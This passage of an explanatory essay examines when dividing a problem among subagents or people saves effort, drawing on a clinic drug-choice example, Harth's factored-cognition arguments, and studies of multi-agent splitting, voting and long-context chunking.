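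Shared training also makes subanswerers more likely to make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did with their identical software. Five copies of one model may all misread a question in the same way. The clinic's 2% limit still holds, because the union bound doesn't require independence. But the pharmacist could no longer rely on the 11.2% limit, even if the recommendation could survive one wrong answer.

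## Problems that divide where little has to be passed

Shared standards shorten every brief, but a subanswerer still has to learn whatever her part depends on elsewhere, and how much that is depends on where the delegator divides the problem. If the clinic gives one person the side effects of B and another its price, neither has to know much about the other's work. But if it divides the side effects between patients under 80 and patients over 80, both people have to read the same trials and learn the same ways of measuring dizziness. The clinic's problem is the same, but the overlap share is much higher when it is divided by age. Under Premise 2, the share depends only on the problem, which leaves out the effect of how the problem is divided.

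### Short answers and short briefs

Rafael Harth, who has written essays on factored cognition, asked how solving a subproblem differs from thinking about the whole problem for an hour, since the thinker learns something new either way. His answer is that a subproblem has a short solution, where the solution means everything about the subproblem that matters for the whole. A chess player who studies a position for an hour will have ideas about many moves, and probably couldn't summarise them briefly. If she works out only whether to move her bishop to e5, she may find that the move is terrible, and she can say so in a few words however long it took her. Harth therefore judges a decomposition by how much complexity it hides.

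He compares this to a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write a 50-line procedure without errors in an hour, 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. Harth thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every line gets harder to write as the program around it grows. But if the program divides into three parts of 300,000 lines, connected only by interfaces (short specifications of how the parts fit together), each team has to understand only its own part and two interfaces. Its job is then barely harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines.

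Suppose, as a rough model, that the time to write a line is proportional to the amount of code the programmer has to keep in mind. Three teams that each see only their own part and 1,000 lines of interfaces then need about a third of the labour the undivided program would take. If each team also has to understand half of the other two parts, they need two thirds of that labour. If each has to understand everything, which is the case premise 2 describes, the division saves nothing. Harth adds that real programs seldom divide as neatly as his example, and that finding the division is part of the work.

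His measure covers only what comes back from a subproblem. It would rate "Should we move our older patients to B?" as ideal to delegate because the answer is yes or no, even though anyone answering it would need the whole problem explained. A matching measure is the length of what the delegator has to send. Delegating a subproblem takes little effort only if both the explanation and the answer are short.

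| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short brief | "Is 1,777 prime?" | "List every published study of B" |
| Long brief | "Is there a mistake anywhere in this program?" | "Rewrite our handbook for patients" |

The chess question belongs in the top left corner because standard notation can describe any position in under 100 characters. Harth's program also does well on both measures, since the interfaces specify what each team must provide and what it will get.

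### Cutting a record at its bridges

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, give a more exact account of where to divide a task. They treat the record of a task as a network of steps. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the record would make the later action clearly worse. Some of these dependencies are bridge edges, meaning that removing just one splits the network in two. Cutting every bridge divides the task into parts that can each go to a different agent.

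They prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the total context the agents carry, as long as the whole record is known. Suppose a task has ten steps of 400 tokens each, and the only link between the first five and the last five, the bridge, runs from step 5 to step 6. A single agent carries no earlier steps at step 1, one at step 2, and so on up to nine at step 10, for a total of 45 steps, or 18,000 tokens. If a second agent takes over at step 6, each agent's own earlier steps add up to 10 in the same way, and the second agent also carries step 5 through all five of its steps. The total is then 25 steps, or 10,000 tokens. The cut can't raise the total because the single agent was already carrying step 5 through those steps, with all the other earlier steps.

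The proof works only if the user's instructions stand outside the network. If they counted as a step on which every later step depended, there would be no bridges, because any two steps would still be connected through the instructions. Leaving them out does not distort the comparison, because a single agent has the instructions in view at each of its ten steps, and two agents with five steps each also have them in view ten times in total. So only explanation written specially for a subagent is extra. Contrary to premise 3, copying the original statement of intent to a subagent adds nothing to this total unless the subagents take more steps than the single agent would have.

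The definition of a bridge is also stricter than it needs to be. A subagent that receives one result from the main agent and sends one back has two links to the main record, and neither is a bridge if the main agent also continues from its own earlier work. Much ordinary delegation has this structure and can still save reading. If the second agent in the example needed steps 4 and 5, the total would be 30 steps, well below 45.

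### Four kinds of work

Yuan and colleagues compared one agent with three general multi-agent methods and with their own system, SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. No method could use more than four agents. The table gives the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), NL2Repo (writing a whole code library from one document), Deep Research Bench II (research reports), and AgentIF-OneDay (everyday office and personal tasks).

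| | Command line | Code library | Research reports | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| General multi-agent methods | 67.5–71.5 | 41.0–47.4 | 48.4–54.4 | 52.7–65.9 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |

On both kinds of programming work, every general method did worse than a single agent, while SAIGE roughly matched it. On everyday tasks, SAIGE led by 18 points. The pattern was the same with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lead on everyday tasks fell to 12 points.

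Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the work. They examined the records afterwards and found fewer bridges in programming tasks. In one command-line record, many steps used results from far back, while in a record of an everyday task, most steps depended only on the ones just before them. This explanation fits the scores, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Graders of the research reports award a point for each item covered, so extra searching can raise the score. SAIGE's agents wrote almost three times as much text as the single agent on those tasks. SAIGE also saved little context, reading only 2% to 5% fewer tokens than one agent on the two benchmarks where it did clearly better.

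### Predicting the cuts

Whether a link is a bridge depends on the finished record, which nobody has when deciding whether to delegate. A link that looks like the only one at step 20 may turn out by step 60 to be one of several. The clinic can't be sure that price and dizziness are separate questions until it has both answers, because the cheap tablet may turn out to be the one that makes people dizzy.

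SAIGE tries to avoid this by predicting one cut at a time as the work proceeds and letting subagents look up earlier results when they need them. On everyday tasks, where the average record had 2.8 bridges, its predictions had an F1 score of 0.66. That score combines the share of predicted cuts that were real with the share of real cuts it found. If the two shares were equal, about a third of the predicted cuts would be false and about a third of the real ones would be missed.

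Splitting a task where it doesn't divide seems to do more damage than failing to split it where it does. A missed split makes one agent read a little more than necessary, but a wrong one may leave a subagent without something it needs and with no way to know. In one command-line task, agents had to build the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. The build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, which the first steps established, but the planned division left out this dependency. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, another kept rebuilding and testing the game while it waited for a working version, and neither could get any further.

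Leaving the plan open also helped. When SAIGE had to decide how to divide the whole task before starting, its score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 68.9. When its subagents couldn't look up earlier results, the score fell to 66.2. The score was highest with a limit of four agents, which is close to the average of 3.8 parts left after removing an average of 2.8 bridges. With a limit of six, the score dropped to 64.0 and the amount of input nearly doubled.

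### A million short briefs

At one extreme, almost nothing has to be passed at any point in a problem. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

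Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The rules and strategy stayed the same, so the researchers wrote them once and a program filled in the rest. Each disk is on one of three pegs, and the order of disks on a peg is fixed, so 32 bits can describe any position. The strategy also requires knowing whether the last move involved the smallest disk, which adds one bit. After half a million moves, a single agent's record would be very long, but an agent would need only 33 bits of it to make the next move.

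The subanswerer doesn't need to know the purpose of the puzzle either. Under the strategy, it moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and makes the only legal move with another disk on the turns between. An agent could follow this perfectly without knowing that the aim was to get the stack to the third peg.

Small steps also made it possible to correct errors by voting. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about 1,000 of the moves would be wrong without voting. Voting would reduce the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole run to about 0.1%, provided that the errors are independent.

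This approach doesn't work on every puzzle, even when the brief is short. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the position is a row of 27 squares and the solution takes only 195 moves. One-step agents running o4-mini, an older reasoning model, failed at this size even with voting. They made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones they gave a wrong answer more than half the time, so voting only confirmed the mistake.

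Pushkin and Abbé had more success when the model worked out eight moves at a time wherever its first votes disagreed, and the system combined predictions from overlapping stretches. This method solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. The one-step agents already had all the information an ideal reader would need, but the actual model did better with a larger piece of the problem to work on. A delegator who divides a problem wherever the brief would be shortest may therefore make the pieces too small.

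### Software that divides only once it exists

Writing a code library is close to the opposite extreme, which is odd because software was Harth's example of work that divides well. The tasks in NL2Repo come from real libraries with a modular design, so someone could describe each finished library as a few parts with clear interfaces.

But the agent starts with a document describing what the library should do, not with those interfaces, and it has to choose the names, file formats and internal functions as it goes. If one agent is writing the code that reads a file while another writes the code that uses it, each needs decisions that the other hasn't made yet. The work of producing the library can therefore have many connections between its parts even when the finished product has very few.

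A delegator can change this by designing the interfaces before dividing the work. Each team in Harth's example can then ignore 600,000 lines that haven't been written yet. The time spent on the design is part of the effort of splitting the work, and it is wasted if the design turns out to be wrong. If someone discovers halfway through that an interface needs another item, they have to tell every team that relies on it.

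The clinic's choice between ordinary and slow-release tablets is a small example of this. If the choice depends on both price and side effects, the pharmacist may have to ask one person before the other, or ask both to report on each kind of tablet.

### The same cut and a different question

Where to cut also depends on what the delegator wants to know. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied models that split a long text into chunks, process each one separately and combine the results. One task was to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Taking the second-smallest number from each chunk doesn't work. If the chunks are (1, 6, 9) and (2, 7, 8), this returns 6 and 7 and loses the right answer, 2. A planning model in their system avoided this by requesting the two smallest numbers from each chunk, which meant passing on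 one extra number per chunk.

The median is much harder to find this way. If a list is split into two equal halves, any number in one half could be the median of the whole list, depending on what is in the other half. A subanswerer who can reply only once therefore has to send back nearly all of their half, whereas the previous problem, with the same list and the same cut, required passing only two numbers. Much less has to be passed if the delegator can ask again. She can ask both subanswerers how many of their numbers are below 500,000, then adjust the figure and repeat. For whole numbers up to a million, about 20 rounds are enough.

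Xu, Zhu and colleagues separate the errors of such a system into three kinds. The first occurs when the answer depends on connections between chunks, which no summary of a single chunk can capture. The second occurs when the model that combines the results does it badly. The third comes from the models reading the chunks, whose mistakes get worse as chunks get longer. Each kind leaves a fraction of the possible score, and the fractions multiply. If they are 90%, 95% and 80%, the system gets 68% of a perfect score.

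Separating the three problems makes it easier to see what a better brief can fix. Better instructions can help with combining, and results improved when the planner wrote them. Smaller chunks reduce confusion from length. Neither helps with the connections between chunks, so a system that loses most of its score on those connections needs to divide the task differently or not at all.

The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunk size made little difference to looking up a value in a list. Splitting usually helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, and weaker models working on chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text. Splitting hurt when the task was to infer a character's identity from a long dialogue, because the clues were spread across the text and the combining model would have needed nearly all of it.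 These models date from 2024, and current ones handle long texts better, but splitting the dialogue would still separate the clues.

### A division designed by experts

People who know a type of problem can sometimes divide it much better than an automatic system does. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, built 588 problems about investors. Each problem contains tables of share prices and a list of trades, and asks which investor could first, or last, have reached a certain profit or loss. They compared three approaches with GPT-5. A single agent that answered five times and took the most common answer was right 57.0% of the time. The best of six systems that design their own teams of agents scored six points higher, at nearly twice the cost. A division that the researchers designed themselves scored 96.5% and cost about 16% more than the single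 agent.

Their design splits the problem by investor. One agent reads the problem and lists the names, the profit target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, another agent then finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculation from those figures alone. The investors' calculations don't affect one another until the end, when only the possible dates matter. An agent working on one investor can ignore the others and most of the price tables.

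The comparison favors splitting because the researchers created the problems with parts that could be done separately. Ordinary Python code also ran their design and picked the winner, so some of the improvement may have come from the code rather than from splitting. The design also needed a capable model. With GPT-4o, it scored 22.6%, against 22.1% for a single agent, because the model kept making mistakes in finding figures and calculating.

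Many of the automatic systems hardly split the problem, so their poor results are not evidence that splitting fails. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that seven of 14 final designs from one system just ran the whole question three times and combined the answers. In another system, when run on GPT-5, agents with different job titles agreed at once in over 90% of cases. Anchan and Sen cite the investor problems as a case where both sides of the dispute about multi-agent systems appear in one table. The systems on the losing side mostly gave every agent the full problem, which saves no reading.

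### Paying for the cut

The researchers could divide the problems well because they understood them. If a delegator always has to understand a problem fully before she can divide it well, the sceptics might seem to be right after all.

This objection is weak in the clinic's case. The pharmacist does the work only once, as with deriving criteria, and a long search for the best division doesn't raise the overlap share.

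She may also need to know less to divide the problem than to solve it. She doesn't have to know B's price or its effect on blood pressure to see that the two can be studied separately. In Ought's relay, someone saw that a program needed a fast test for prime numbers before anyone had solved the problem.

The objection is more serious where no one can understand the whole, as in Ought's tree of assistants or the oversight of very capable AI. There everyone, including the person at the top, has to choose how to divide the problem with only partial knowledge of it. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their main experiment by supplying the steps and the strategy in advance. They say it is an open question whether some important problems have no such division, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

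They did test automatic splitting on a small scale, with multiplication. Agents proposed ways to break a product into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits. But multiplication is a very favourable case, because any model has been trained on many explanations of how to break up a product, and each part needs to be given only two numbers.

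That knowledge came from earlier problems of the same type, and a delegator can likewise spread the time spent finding a good division over many similar problems. In the earlier arithmetic, splitting the easy problem among five people at 10% overlap saved 5.8 hours. If finding a good division takes an extra 20 hours, the clinic recovers that time by the fourth problem. If designing the investor problems took 40 hours, that comes to about four minutes for each of the 588.

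Trial and error can also replace some of the understanding. Xu, Zhu and colleagues chose their chunk size by trying each size on a few sample documents, without having to work out why one was best. For all three models they tested, five samples per size were enough to match the best score from an exhaustive search on one set of questions. For summaries, one of the models needed ten. Trial and error requires a supply of similar tasks and a way to score the results, and the clinic has neither if it changes drugs once every few years.

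A standing division works well only when the tasks are similar. The fixed template of who, what, when, where, why and how usually made fact-checking less accurate. The clinic might reuse its division into effectiveness, cost, interactions and side effects for ten changes of tablet, then apply it to a drug given as a monthly injection. A nurse must visit each patient to give the injection, which raises the cost. But the nurse will also notice who has become unsteady, which may prevent some falls, so cost and safety are no longer separate questions. The person working on cost might propose saving money by having patients come to the clinic, without knowing that the home visits may prevent falls.
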